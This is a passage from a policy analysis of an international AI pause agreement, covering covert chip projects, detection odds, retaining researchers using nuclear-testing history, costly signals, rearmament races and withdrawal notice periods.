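The UN Scientific Advisory Board's first technical argument for verifying AI agreements through chips is that AI needs compute. That argument would fail if researchers published an algorithm efficient enough for modest hardware, as some critics of Plan A expect. One reader of the plan pointed out that 1.5 million H100-equivalents can do at least 1.5 million petaFLOP a second (a petaFLOP is 10^15 operations), and put the needs of a human brain at one petaFLOP a second. By that estimate, a project with that many chips could run more than a million AIs if it learned to make them as efficient as a brain.

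One of the plan's writers replied that sudden advances that need far less compute than frontier systems use have been rare, and that people have tried for decades to imitate the brain without success. This is a fair reason to think such a discovery is unlikely in any one year, but it is less reassuring over a ten-year agreement in which capable AI systems help with the research.

Smaller advances would also speed up a covert project. If it alone used an invention as important as the transformer, which cut the compute needed about sevenfold, its speed under the square-root rule would rise from 7% to 19%. Steady progress could eventually have a larger effect. At the historical rate of roughly three to 3.5 times a year, algorithms would become 200 times more efficient in four to five years, and a project with 500,000 chips could do what once took 100 million. Legal developers would have the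 same algorithms and stay ahead, but their lead would not help if the danger were a model that anyone could use to start a pandemic. Astral Codex Ten concludes that once a university's computers are enough to train a dangerous AI, no agreement between distrustful states can work.

### Why the size of the legal stock matters

A hidden project is more dangerous when the legal world has fewer chips. Some supporters of a complete halt want governments to dismantle most existing chips and the factories that make them. One of Plan A's authors replied that 100,000 hidden chips would bring little strategic advantage against Plan A's enormous legal stock, but that after a dismantling they might belong to the most powerful AI project in the world, and nobody would have the chips to counter it. By 2040 such a project might have improved its algorithms tenfold or a hundredfold and be a few years from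 automating AI research.

A supporter of dismantling replied that governments willing to destroy their own chip industries would be too afraid of AI to cheat. The supporter estimated a chance of over 70% that spies would uncover a covert project, and thought other countries would then very likely bomb it. Fear may well restrain most governments, but a leader who thought the rival was cheating might start a project as insurance. The project's hidden chips would wear out, though, and it could not replace them without working factories.

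Building more chips makes a hidden project relatively weaker, but it also makes inspection harder. The table shows what inspectors would need to account for before they could rule out a secret project with 500,000 H100-equivalents. It follows Plan A's projected growth and assumes that half of the legal chips are used for research.

| Legal stock (H100-equivalents) | Share inspectors must account for | Secret effort compared with legal research compute |
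|---|---|---|
| 2 million, after a 99% cut | 75% | 50% |
| 200 million | 99.75% | 0.5% |
| 20 billion | 99.9975% | 0.005% |
| 2 trillion | 99.999975% | 0.00005% |

The higher shares are more achievable than they look if inspectors only have to count chips, because inspectors at the factories could track new chips from the day they were made, which they could not do for chips sold years before. Checking how the chips are used is harder. In a declared stock of 20 billion, inspectors would have to be sure that not even 500,000 chips, or one in 40,000, were being used for forbidden research. A project that could secretly use much more of the legal stock might cause the week-long explosion that Davidson of Forethought warns about. A hidden site with 500,000 chips could not progress nearly that fast, so as the legal stock grows, the more urgent danger shifts to data centres that inspectors already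 know about.

### The chance of staying hidden

A slow project must also avoid discovery for many years. Inspectors could use satellite images in addition to the sales records, electricity data and informants that the MIRI draft relies on.

Satellite images are most useful for large sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes how analysts recognise the main halls, electrical substations, cooling towers and rows of backup generators of data centres that draw at least 50 to 100 megawatts. At sites in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee, the images contradicted some of what the companies had announced. At the efficiency of Amazon's New Carlisle site, 500,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 800 megawatts, though newer chips would need less. Satellite images cannot show which chips are inside a building or what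 those chips are computing.

The longer a hidden project runs, the more likely inspectors are to find it. At the start of Gan's agreement, a 32% chance of detection within a year is just enough to deter cheating. If that yearly chance stayed the same, the chance of detection over ten years would be 98%. This figure is too high if the cheat is most likely to be discovered while diverting the chips, because a project that survived its first year would then be harder to find.

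The AI Futures Project hopes new technology will help with this later stage. It wants faster work on lie detectors and on AI auditors that can inspect sensitive records without revealing them. One of its members expects these tools to make governments very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists. That is a demanding standard for lie detectors, which would have to work on officials trained to keep secrets.

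### Cheating and breakdown

One member of the team behind the plan estimates around a 20% chance that a covert project overtakes the deal within ten years or comes close enough to force a response. Another estimates about a 10% chance that a project reaches the level of top human experts undetected before 2040. The two estimates are compatible because a project that inspectors discovered late could force a response without ever reaching that level.

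The group thinks the deal is much more likely to break down openly, and gives a 50% chance that it collapses or seriously degrades in its first ten years. The person who gave the 20% estimate expects a breakdown to turn out slightly better than a successful covert project, but not by enough to make cheating the larger risk. All these odds are personal judgements, and the group wants a more careful study of how often past agreements failed. The two dangers also overlap, since the discovery of a covert project could end the deal.

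The odds also depend on when the deal begins. In the scenario, the governments act about a year before AI can automate programmers' work. One author warns that covert projects would be much more worrying if the deal began after that point, because a cheater would start with AI systems that could already do much of the research.

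## Keeping the researchers and the know-how needed to resume

Powered chips are of little use without people who know how to train a frontier model on them. If those people have left, a state has to replace them before it can return to full speed. In Gan's main example, each month needed to restart shortens the time a mutual pause can hold by about four months. The best evidence on how to keep a stopped programme ready comes from nuclear testing, which the United States suspended in 1958 and again in 1992.

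### How the test moratorium of 1958 ended

In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to suspend American nuclear tests for a year, and possibly longer, while diplomats negotiated a test ban. The Soviet Union kept testing until that November, and then neither country tested for almost three years. On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union began a series of 45 tests in 65 days, including the largest bomb ever exploded. The fullest inside history is *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1985) by Ogle, a physicist who led test work at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. In the foreword, a former director of the Livermore laboratory writes that there was every sign the Soviet Union had prepared carefully while its diplomats were still negotiating.

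President Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September 1961, and the first took place in Nevada ten days later. The laboratories could move that fast because they had kept most of their test staff busy with related work. Some designed Plowshare explosions to dig harbours and canals. Others studied how to detect underground tests from their seismic waves, and contractors moved experienced staff to other jobs inside their firms. Los Alamos also had five devices ready to test by May, when planning for a return to testing picked up. Four colleagues finished Ogle's book after he died, and they call this readiness fortuitous because nobody had kept the staff together for that purpose.

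Resuming tests in the Pacific was much harder. In August 1959 officials disbanded the scientific group that had run overseas tests for more than ten years. The Army's presence at Eniwetok, the test site in the Marshall Islands, shrank from 1,000 people to 20 within a year, and the task force closed two months before the Soviet tests. When the Pacific tests resumed in April 1962, they required 12,000 men, 100 aircraft and 40 ships. Ogle, the operation's scientific director, told Time that such preparations normally took two years, and that his staff were "cutting corners right and left", though not on safety.

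The two cases differ in more than staffing. Pacific tests needed ships and islands, and part of the delay was political, since Kennedy did not authorise them until late April. But Ogle thought disbanding the scientific group was possibly the most serious single step in losing the ability to test in the atmosphere. Without the group, the task force no longer understood what the laboratories needed.

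An Air Force squadron that collected samples from radioactive clouds came closer to surviving intact. Its crews had to be highly skilled, and planning and training for a test series normally began six months to a year ahead. Two commanders kept much of the squadron together by giving it other work, including support for tests of nuclear rocket engines. The squadron still worried that it would face further cuts if it could not find more work.

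### Paying for readiness after 1963

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban all nuclear tests except those underground. American military chiefs feared that the treaty would cause "euphoria" and lead the country to drop its guard. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, they made their support conditional on four safeguards. The government would test vigorously underground, maintain laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists, stay ready to resume atmospheric tests promptly, and improve its detection of foreign tests. President Kennedy gave these assurances in writing, which helped win over the Senate's Republican leader, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

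The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons laboratories, soon asked Congress for money. At a hearing that October, recorded in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *AEC Supplemental Authorizing Legislation, Fiscal Year 1964* (1963), the commission's chairman estimated that becoming ready for atmospheric tests would cost about $121 million over 20 months, and staying ready would cost $20 million to $25 million a year. The money would pay for instrumented aircraft, stocks of rockets and equipment, construction in the Pacific, and regular air exercises. The goal was to be able to test an existing weapon within two months of a decision to test, a new design within three, and the effects of a weapon within six.

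The commission also wanted nearly $18 million for 12 building projects, including a larger cafeteria. Congressman Craig Hosmer asked whether one of the new laboratories was partly meant to give scientists "eyeball evidence" that would encourage them to stay. General Betts, who directed the commission's weapons programme, replied, "Partly." But Los Alamos had needed more room for that laboratory's work since about 1954, so the safeguards also paid for things Los Alamos managers already wanted.

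The safeguards that gave scientists daily work lasted longest. Underground tests continued until 1992, and the laboratories are still open. Readiness for atmospheric tests, which mostly meant standing by, had collapsed by 1975, when the Air Force withdrew its support. President Ford dropped the word "promptly" from the commitment the next year, and in 1993 Congress barred any spending on this readiness. Abandoning it was probably reasonable, because underground tests had proved more useful than expected. But Plan A proposes a deal lasting ten years, only slightly less time than the United States maintained its readiness for atmospheric tests, which it never resumed.

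### Readiness after 34 years without a test

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) reports that the United States could resume underground testing 24 to 36 months after a presidential decision. The stated policy is to be able to test a weapon from the stockpile, with limited instruments, within 36 months. Drew Walter, a Pentagon official, thought a test with minimal instruments would take only months, according to Defense Daily's *DoE Could be Ready to Go With Minimal Nuke Test in Nevada*.

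Environmental, health and safety rules explain some of the official delay. A 2012 study found that complying with them would take longer than restoring equipment or meeting the technical requirements, and the president could waive them in an emergency. But the 36-month policy already assumes the government will overcome legal barriers, so Walter probably also had a much simpler test in mind.

| Type of test | What the staff had been doing | Time to a first test |
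|---|---|---|
| Underground, 1961 | Related work for almost three years | 10 days after Kennedy's order |
| Atmospheric, 1962 | Other jobs, after the overseas group disbanded | Nearly 8 months after the first Soviet test |
| Atmospheric, goal set in 1963 | Standing by, with regular exercises | 2 to 6 months |
| Underground, official estimate in 2025 | Computer modelling and small experiments since 1992 | 24 to 36 months |

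The laboratories stay in practice through experiments that compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. They had done 34 of these by May 2024 and plan to do three a year by the end of the decade. The government has had no separate budget for test readiness since 2010. It relies instead on wider research programmes, for which it requested $4.2 billion in the 2026 budget year.

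Even with that money, experienced people retire. An engineer who was 30 at the last test is now 64. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) cites a finding that 40% of essential workers at the laboratories were over 50, up from 34% ten years earlier. *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, reports that the agency had chosen 46 facilities for investment over 20 years but had not fully assessed the workforce it would need. Being able to resume testing in two or three years may be enough for a country that already has thousands of working weapons, but a similar delay would be far too long for a paused AI leader whose rival could catch up within a year.

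### Skill that records do not carry

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that experts don't record because they learned it by practice and may not be aware of using it. For *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American weapons designers, who said their work depended heavily on judgement. Their computer programs only approximated an explosion, so designers had to know when to trust the results, which newcomers learned over years of working beside experienced colleagues. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if design and testing stopped for long enough, the skill would die out with the people who had it, and a later generation would have to reinvent much of it.

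They also pointed out that countries with information about the first bombs still took years to build their own. Soviet spies obtained a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, and the Soviet Union tested a copy four years later. The delay is weaker evidence that tacit knowledge mattered than it looks, because Soviet engineers also had to build the reactors and plants that made the plutonium.

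The United States' trouble remaking Fogbank, a secret material used in a missile warhead, is better evidence. The government stopped making it around 1989 and about a decade later needed more to refurbish the warheads. A 2009 GAO audit found that the weapons agency had kept few records of the process and that almost everyone who knew it had left. The agency spent $69 million on the resulting problems. Engineers at Los Alamos eventually traced one problem to an impurity in an ingredient. The old process had depended on the impurity, which modern cleaning removed. The original workers hadn't known that it mattered, so better records would not have included it, though an experienced worker might have noticed sooner that the new batches were wrong.

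AI researchers have tacit knowledge too. They judge which small experiments will still work at a hundred times the scale, which data to mix, and whether a strange result halfway through a training run is harmless. But much of their work already exists as code, and small experiments are easier to repeat than nuclear tests. Researchers can rerun one in hours, whereas an underground nuclear test in 1961 cost $2 million to $4 million. A paused laboratory could therefore check its records while the people who wrote them were still there, by asking a new team to repeat an old, permitted training run from the archive and then adding whatever the archive left out.

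Engineers can also build their skills into software. When Meta trained OPT-175B on about 1,000 chips in 2021, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts in two months. Three years later, it trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips and recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, but software handled all but three without much manual work. Skill in keeping a large cluster running therefore seems less likely to be lost during a pause than skill in choosing what to train.

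AI know-how also goes out of date faster than knowledge of weapons design. A team that stopped work for three years would remember methods its rivals had since replaced. For a pause of a year or two, keeping researchers in practice matters more than preventing them from forgetting.

### Who has the know-how in AI, and where they might go

Few people know how to build a frontier model. If the original signers of "Pacing the Frontier" really were about 4% of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the three companies employ at most about 30,000 people. Many of them work in sales, support or security, so the number whose loss would delay a restart is much smaller. By comparison, American nuclear weapons sites employ about 59,000 contractors, according to GAO.

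These researchers change jobs often. The venture capital firm SignalFire reported in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's staff were still there two years after joining, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. That June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Two former OpenAI employees who had co-founded the start-up Thinking Machines Lab returned to OpenAI in January 2026. A laboratory that lost people to other American companies during a pause might recover them within weeks if it could pay them enough.

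Moves between countries are rarer and harder to reverse. The Carnegie Endowment found that 87 of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still in the United States in 2025. But Stanford's AI Index reported in April 2026 that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the latest year alone. China also depends less than it once did on people trained abroad. The Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of about 200 DeepSeek researchers had never left China to study or work.

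The Chinese government has more direct ways to keep its experts. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly because they feared the travellers would reveal secrets. Those who went anyway had to report their plans first and brief officials afterwards. The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. Such restrictions could keep a team in the country during a pause, but they would not maintain its skills, and they might discourage Chinese researchers abroad from coming home.

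The United States would have to rely mostly on pay and interesting work to keep its researchers. In a unilateral pause, foreign companies could still offer them a chance to work at the frontier, so the pausing state might lose people to the rival it feared. In a mutual pause, researchers would be more likely to leave for universities, finance, robotics and start-ups that build products on existing models. Countries outside the agreement could also recruit them. Much of researchers' pay is in company shares, so a pause that lowered share prices would make these offers more tempting.

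Government could make up the difference fairly cheaply. Paying 1,000 key researchers $1 million each would cost $1 billion a year, or about 3% of what Amazon's New Carlisle data centre cost. The $1 million figure is only illustrative, and some researchers already earn far more. But even at five times that amount, keeping the team would cost much less than keeping a large site idle.

### Work that keeps a paused team in practice

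The United States lost its readiness for atmospheric tests despite funding it. The colleagues who completed Ogle's history concluded that a country can resume quickly only if it keeps essential people active in "closely related and clearly useful" work. AI companies are well placed to do this because, if they keep serving existing models, the engineers who run large clusters will still maintain the same machines and fix the same kinds of failures.

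Many of the others can do safety research. Researchers who test models for dangerous abilities, study their internal workings or train them to behave better use many of the same tools as those who make models more capable. Moving capability researchers and their compute to this work during a pause would keep the researchers together and produce something valuable even if the pause never ended.

Neither kind of work gives anyone practice at planning a training run larger than any before it. In a complete halt, the people who plan these runs would have nothing to organise, like the Pacific test group in 1959. In 1978 the Carter administration decided that any complete test ban should last only a few years and allow very small nuclear explosions, partly so that the laboratories could resume full tests when it expired. That treaty was never concluded, but an AI agreement could similarly leave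 these people a smaller version of their job by permitting training runs well below the frontier. Plan A, under which training continues until the mid-2030s, should make it easier to keep researchers than MIRI's stricter draft would.

Small experiments can also give a team false confidence. Robert Thorn, deputy director of Los Alamos, told Congress in 1985 that during the moratorium his laboratory had certified some weapons it had never tested. When testing resumed, some of those weapons proved sound and others did not. Thorn blamed the pressures of the time and too much faith in theory. His laboratory wanted to keep testing, so he had reason to stress these failures. But an AI team resuming work after a long pause would face the same temptation to trust forecasts it had not checked with a large training run, while its government wanted it to hurry.

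### If AI does the research

A sceptic could argue that the effort to keep researchers is becoming unnecessary. If AI systems do most of the research, a paused state needs to keep only its weights, code and records. The newest evidence gives this argument some support. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its Claude models had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

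Google DeepMind gave a more cautious account in October, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company saw no significant speed-up in its overall progress. The 88% figure covers any human involvement in a code change, while the earlier figure concerns who led a piece of research. Both companies still needed people for most of the work they measured.

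A state that paused in late 2026 therefore could not restart at full speed without its researchers. A state that paused a few years later might be able to, if the share at Anthropic kept rising anywhere near as fast as it did between February and August. Losing staff would then delay the restart less, which is one advantage of a late pause to weigh against its shorter warning time.

AI agents may also reduce the problem of tacit knowledge. An agent's commands and results can go straight into a log, so its work is much easier to reconstruct than that of the people who made Fogbank. A saved model can also do the work again. But the logs may lack the judgement of the people who chose the agents' tasks and rejected their bad ideas. Nobody has shown that a model and an archive could restart a frontier programme after a year without its staff, so a government would be unwise to assume this and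 let its researchers go. A company could test the idea at little cost by having a few newcomers and its AI agents try to repeat an earlier project from the records alone.

### The same team can serve a cheat

Everything that keeps a team ready to resume also helps a state that plans to defect. A government that had kept its researchers together on safety work could move some of them to a secret project without hiring anyone. In 1961, the Soviet Union prepared extensively for weapons tests during negotiations, and the United States hid preparations too, on a smaller scale. Ogle recounts that in May General Betts had the Nevada site keep its tunnelling crews and charge them to the seismic detection programme, although some of their work served weapons testing. Betts worried that disclosure would suggest the United States was negotiating in bad faith, and in June he could see no way to drill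 the holes that Los Alamos wanted without drawing attention.

The work that best keeps researchers' skills fresh can also be the best cover for banned research. Project Plowshare, the US programme for peaceful nuclear explosions, used devices and measurements so similar to those of weapons tests that officials privately recognised it could easily hide such tests. Safety research could also hide capability research. An agreement could require retained teams to work at declared sites and let inspectors interview them, which would make it riskier to move them secretly to banned work. Even then, the teams' readiness to resume might give their government enough of an advantage to alarm a rival.

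If AI replaces the researchers, cheating requires fewer people. The leaders of a covert project that depends on hundreds of experts have to trust every one of them for years, and colleagues may notice when the experts disappear. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov suspected a secret American bomb project because Western physicists had stopped publishing about fission. Intelligence agencies could likewise watch for well-known AI researchers who stop publishing, but a project run mostly by AI agents would need to hide only a few researchers.

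## Why restraint that is easy to reverse may not reassure a rival

The running chips, stored weights and practised researchers that let a paused state recover quickly would be just as useful to a state that cheats. Each government therefore wants its own restraint to be easy to undo, in case the rival cheats, and the rival's restraint to be hard to undo. They can't both have this. If both keep the ability to restart quickly, each faces a rival that could be back at full speed within weeks. If both give it up, neither could respond quickly if the other cheated using hidden chips.

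Nuclear powers have long faced the same difficulty. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), they resist even balanced restraint partly because they fear a rival wants to remove their regimes, and partly because of arms industries and officials who plan for the worst case. Such officials would judge a rival's paused AI programme by what it could do after a restart, whatever the rival said about its intentions.

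### What a gesture has to cost

The political scientist Andrew Kydd argues in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) that a friendly gesture shows good intent only if a state with hostile plans would lose too much by making it. Scholars call such gestures costly signals. In December 1988, for example, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw 5,000 tanks from three Eastern European allies. A government planning to invade Western Europe would have needed those tanks, while one that only wanted to defend itself could spare them.

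An invented example shows why this is harder in AI. Suppose two governments are considering a pause, and each suspects the other may cheat. An open race on equal terms is worth zero to each. An honest government gains 5 from a pause that both sides keep, and a cheat expects to gain 8 if its rival trusts it. Either kind of government could stop training but stay ready to restart within a month, losing 0.5 from delayed products. It could instead destroy half its chips. An honest government would then lose 3 because its customers would get worse service, while a cheat would lose 9 because it needs those chips for its secret advance.

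| | Pause with a one-month restart | Half the chips destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Honest government's result if both keep the pause | 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| Cheat's result if its rival trusts it | 8 − 0.5 = 7.5 | 8 − 9 = −1 |
| Who would make the gesture | Honest governments and cheats | Only honest governments |
| Honest government's result if the rival cheats | −1 | −10 |
| Confidence in the rival that the honest government needs | 18% | 83% |

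The one-month pause is worthwhile for both honest and cheating governments, so a rival that thought cheating 50% likely before the pause should still think so afterwards. Destroying chips would show that a government is honest, but would leave it very vulnerable if its rival is cheating. If p is an honest government's confidence that its rival is also honest, it should destroy the chips only if 2p is greater than 10(1 − p). This requires p to be above about 83%, and two governments that trusted each other that much would have little need for such proof.

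Smaller steps reduce how much an honest government can lose. If both governments destroy the chips in five equal rounds, and each stops when the other fails to match it, an honest government that meets a cheat loses only 2. It then needs to be just over 50% confident that its rival is honest before it begins, or about 33% confident with ten rounds. But the rewards must also come in small portions. If the rival stopped all its training after the first round, a cheat could give up 1.8 in that round, gain the full 8 and skip the remaining rounds.

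AI has no close equivalent to Gorbachev's withdrawal of tanks from Eastern Europe, because an honest state needs the same chips to answer a secret advance as a cheat needs to make one. Admitting inspectors is a better candidate for a credible signal because a cheat has more to fear from them, although honest governments also have reasons to keep them out.

### Whether the ability to rebuild can deter

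Some supporters of nuclear disarmament have seen the ability to restart weapons production quickly as a safeguard. The idea goes back to the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946, the American study behind the Baruch Plan. Christopher Ford, who had worked on arms control at the State Department, recounts the reasoning in *Is “Weaponless Deterrence” Possible?* (2010). A government might hesitate to seize the internationally run nuclear plants on its territory if it expected others to respond by seizing theirs and building bombs too.

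The journalist Jonathan Schell made the fullest case in *The Abolition* (1984). The New Republic's *Nuclear Idealism, Nuclear Realism* describes the plan as a freeze on nuclear weapons, then an agreement to abolish them, and finally defences against missiles. Countries would keep the ability to build new bombs. According to a reader's letter in The New York Review of Books, Schell hoped that they could rearm in about a month. Lord Zuckerman, a former chief scientific adviser to the British government, replied that this was impossible for a country that had given up everything it had. Defences could give a cheat's victims some of the time they needed to rebuild by stopping its first few missiles. But Ford points out that a cheat with defences of its own could break out more safely.

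Schell still held the main idea a quarter of a century later. In The Nation's *Reaching Zero*, he argued that deterrence continues after the last bomb is gone, because the knowledge that lets one state cheat also lets others respond in kind. He expected conventional forces to be enough to deal with a cheater. But in *The Power of Abolition*, he accepted that if Russia cheated, other countries could stop it only by returning to nuclear arms. An AI agreement between the United States and China would depend on the same kind of threat from the first day.

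### The race to rearm

The economist Thomas Schelling, who helped create the theory of nuclear deterrence, thought disarmed powers would be more dangerous to each other in a crisis. In 1976 he asked whether India, which had tested one device, "had" the bomb. He answered that it had the people, laboratories and equipment to make bombs if it decided to, much as Switzerland could have an army tomorrow if it decided today. Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, concluded that the useful answer is a schedule of how many weapons a government could produce and how soon. The first two American bombs took about five years, but he thought India might now need a few weeks or less.

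If war looked likely, every government with such a schedule would have to assume that the others were about to use theirs. Schelling expected a frantic race to build bombs. "Whoever gets the first few weapons will coerce or preempt," he wrote. The winner could use its first bombs to destroy its enemy's laboratories and stores, or threaten to do so unless the enemy let in teams to dismantle them. Charles Glaser had already warned in *The Flawed Case for Nuclear Disarmament* (1998) that a crisis could start a race to rearm, with a large advantage for whoever finished first.

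Unequal rebuilding times make this worse. Ford (2011), in *Nuclear Deterrence with Unusable Weapons?*, notes that the slower state has to start earlier in a crisis. If one country needs 30 days to make a bomb and its rival needs 40, the rival must begin ten days sooner to finish at the same time. Its leaders have ten fewer days for diplomacy, and the faster country, knowing this, will be quick to treat any odd activity as the start of rebuilding.

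In *Freezer Burn, Part II*, Alex Bollfrass (2009) of the Stimson Center, a Washington research group, argues that Schelling overrated the advantage of rearming first, because destroying cities has never won a war and a few bombs are poor weapons against armies. He also points out that major powers would disarm only after accepting this view and agreeing on a swift conventional response to cheating, so governments would weigh the consequences before rearming. This is a fair objection to Schelling's claim that the urge to strike first would dominate. It is less convincing in the case Schelling feared most, where one side is losing a major war and has little left to protect.

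Another reply is to match countries' rebuilding times so that nobody can win the race. Ford (2011), in *Weapons Reconstitution and Strategic Stability*, calls this "essentially impossible" because countries have different bomb designs, missiles and factories, and each would keep looking for ways to rebuild faster, in what he calls a "racing race". Skills would also fade at different rates, so a country might discover that its rival had become much quicker at rebuilding, though neither had planned it.

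Governments could also protect their factories from the winner of the race, and some analysts proposed deep tunnels for this. Ford objects that a country must protect every link between the factory and a usable weapon. To eliminate a missile on a patrolling submarine, an enemy must destroy the missile or the submarine. If the warhead is in pieces, the missile is in storage and the submarine is in port, an attack on any one of them, or on the roads between them, would be enough to prevent the weapon's use. Britain and France had each concentrated their weapons work at one site. Spreading it out would have been possible but very expensive.

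Ford also found a gap in Schell's logic. The threat to rebuild deters a state that wants bombs only to offset other countries' bombs, but such a state would have no reason to break out of a disarmed world. A state that feared a neighbour's stronger army might want the bomb even if everyone else then rearmed. Similarly, a government might want better AI models to control its own population or revive its economy. The threat of an American restart would do little to deter it, because it isn't mainly trying to get ahead of the United States.

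Ford began his study hopeful that the ability to rebuild weapons could work as a deterrent, but ended it doubtful. He still thought that keeping factories ready could persuade governments to accept smaller arsenals. That modest use of readiness seems the best guide for AI.

The value of a short lead determines how far the rest of the argument applies. A laboratory that restarts a week before its rival usually cannot do anything comparable to bombing the rival's factories. The exception is a very fast intelligence explosion, which Davidson fears could result from a large compute overhang. This would make quick restarts dangerous even if both countries had the same number of chips.

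### When openness makes a state less safe

Inspectors could reassure a rival that nobody was preparing to restart, but they would also learn things that a hostile government could use. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this tradeoff is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. For many weapons, no level of monitoring does both, so states keep arming even though an agreement would be cheaper. They find evidence of this in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

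Iraq had grounds for its fears. In the 1990s American intelligence used United Nations weapons inspections to eavesdrop on the services that protected Saddam Hussein, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq in December 1998, hours after the inspectors left. Schelling raised a similar problem with proposals to store warheads away from their missiles. If inspectors can visit the stores, a government can no longer hide them from an attacker.

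Large AI data centres are easier to open up in this respect, because satellites can already find them. But the sensitive information is inside, and an inspection of how quickly a country could restart would be especially revealing. It would identify the power equipment, network parts and few hundred people needed for a restart, showing an enemy what to attack or whom to recruit. If the country had let its readiness decay, the inspection would also show its rival that there were months in which to exploit a secret advance. An honest but badly prepared government would therefore have good reason to refuse.

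Inspectors could reduce the danger by reporting only whether a site had kept the rules, as in proposed schemes for analysing data-centre records on shared computers. This would work better for past training runs than for readiness, because the rival wants to know how soon the other side could return to full speed, which is itself a military secret.

### What the naval treaties gave in notice

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 combined steps that were hard to reverse with a clear way to leave the treaty. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to scrap many large warships, build almost no new battleships for ten years, and limit any later ones to 35,000 tons. The American secretary of state had opened the conference by offering to scrap 30 ships, half of them still under construction. That would have been a large sacrifice for a country planning a naval race, but the offer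 was conditional on the others scrapping ships too, so the United States did not expose itself by going first. The United States also promised not to fortify Guam or the Philippines, which made it harder to attack Japan from there.

The treaty ran for about 14 years by Finke's count. After that, any member could end it for everyone with two years' notice, without giving a reason. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934. The limits lapsed at the end of 1936, and Britain began building two battleships the next day.

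| First new battleship | Construction began | Entered service | Time since Japan's notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *King George V* (Britain) | January 1937 | December 1940 | 6 years |
| *North Carolina* (United States) | October 1937 | April 1941 | 6 years 3 months |
| *Yamato* (Japan) | November 1937 | December 1941 | 7 years |

Japan ended the treaty but was the last of the three countries to get a new battleship. The two years of notice were shorter than the time needed to build one, but they gave the other navies time to prepare designs and order parts. Each ship then took three and a half to four years to build, which gave the navies more time to learn what their rivals were building. But Japan hid the *Yamato*'s size, and other navies did not know that it was far larger than any battleship they were building.

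Notice was less useful to countries whose industries had shrunk. Few British firms could still make heavy armour after the long break in construction, and the navy bought some from Czechoslovakia. Britain also had to choose its new ships' guns in 1935, while the treaty was still in force, because guns and turrets took so long to make. It chose 14-inch guns, hoping Japan would accept that size as a new limit.

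Britain, France and the United States agreed in 1936 to limit battleship guns to 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 inches if Japan had not accepted it by April 1937. Japan refused, and the United States redesigned the *North Carolina* to carry 16-inch guns. Britain kept the smaller guns because changing them would have delayed its ships. In 1938 the three countries used a similar clause to raise the limit on tonnage. These "escalator" clauses let the members respond together to a country outside the treaty without abandoning all their limits, but they only helped navies that could still change their plans.

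Japan also showed how a state can comply with arms limits in ways that are easy to reverse. A 1930 treaty restricted cruisers with 8-inch guns, so Japan gave four new cruisers 6.1-inch guns but designed them to take larger turrets, which it fitted in 1939 and 1940. It also built two submarine support ships that it could convert into small aircraft carriers, and both were carriers by early 1942. An inspector who counted guns and carriers in 1935 would not have learned that the ships were designed for conversion.

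### Notice and restart times for AI

Between the wars, slow shipbuilding gave rival navies years of warning. AI developers would not have that much warning of each other's moves, because data centres that had stayed in use could return to training within days. Advance notice would therefore have to provide most of the protection that slow shipbuilding gave.

Finke recommends that states give four months' notice before withdrawing. That is short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements, although New START required only three months. Finke chose the period with an outsider in mind, one that would still have to build a data centre. Four months could also protect members against one another if the departing state kept to the limits until the last day and every other member could restart in less time than that. Inspectors would have to stay for the whole period, because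 otherwise the departing state could start early and gain a lead.

A notice period can also give diplomats time to prevent a withdrawal. North Korea announced in 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then reversed its decision before the notice ran out. But it left in 2003, and many governments still do not accept that the withdrawal was valid. AI negotiators should settle in advance who decides whether a notice is valid, because a dispute over this would use up the four months.

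For declared sites, equal restart times matter more than short ones. Suppose a state breaks the agreement openly and needs r₁ weeks to return to full speed. The other state takes d weeks to notice and decide, then r₂ weeks to restart. It gets back to full speed later than the first by:

d + r₂ − r₁

If both states need the same time to restart, the honest state falls behind only by the time it takes to notice the other's restart and decide to respond. If both need eight weeks to restart and the honest state takes three to notice and decide, it resumes training three weeks after its rival. The delay would be the same if both could restart in a day. But the eight-week restart leaves five weeks after the decision in which neither state has trained anything new and diplomats can still persuade both to stop. If the honest state needs 12 weeks to restart and its rival needs eight, it resumes seven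 weeks after its rival. Matched restart times offer no protection against a hidden site that never stopped, because that site doesn't need to restart.

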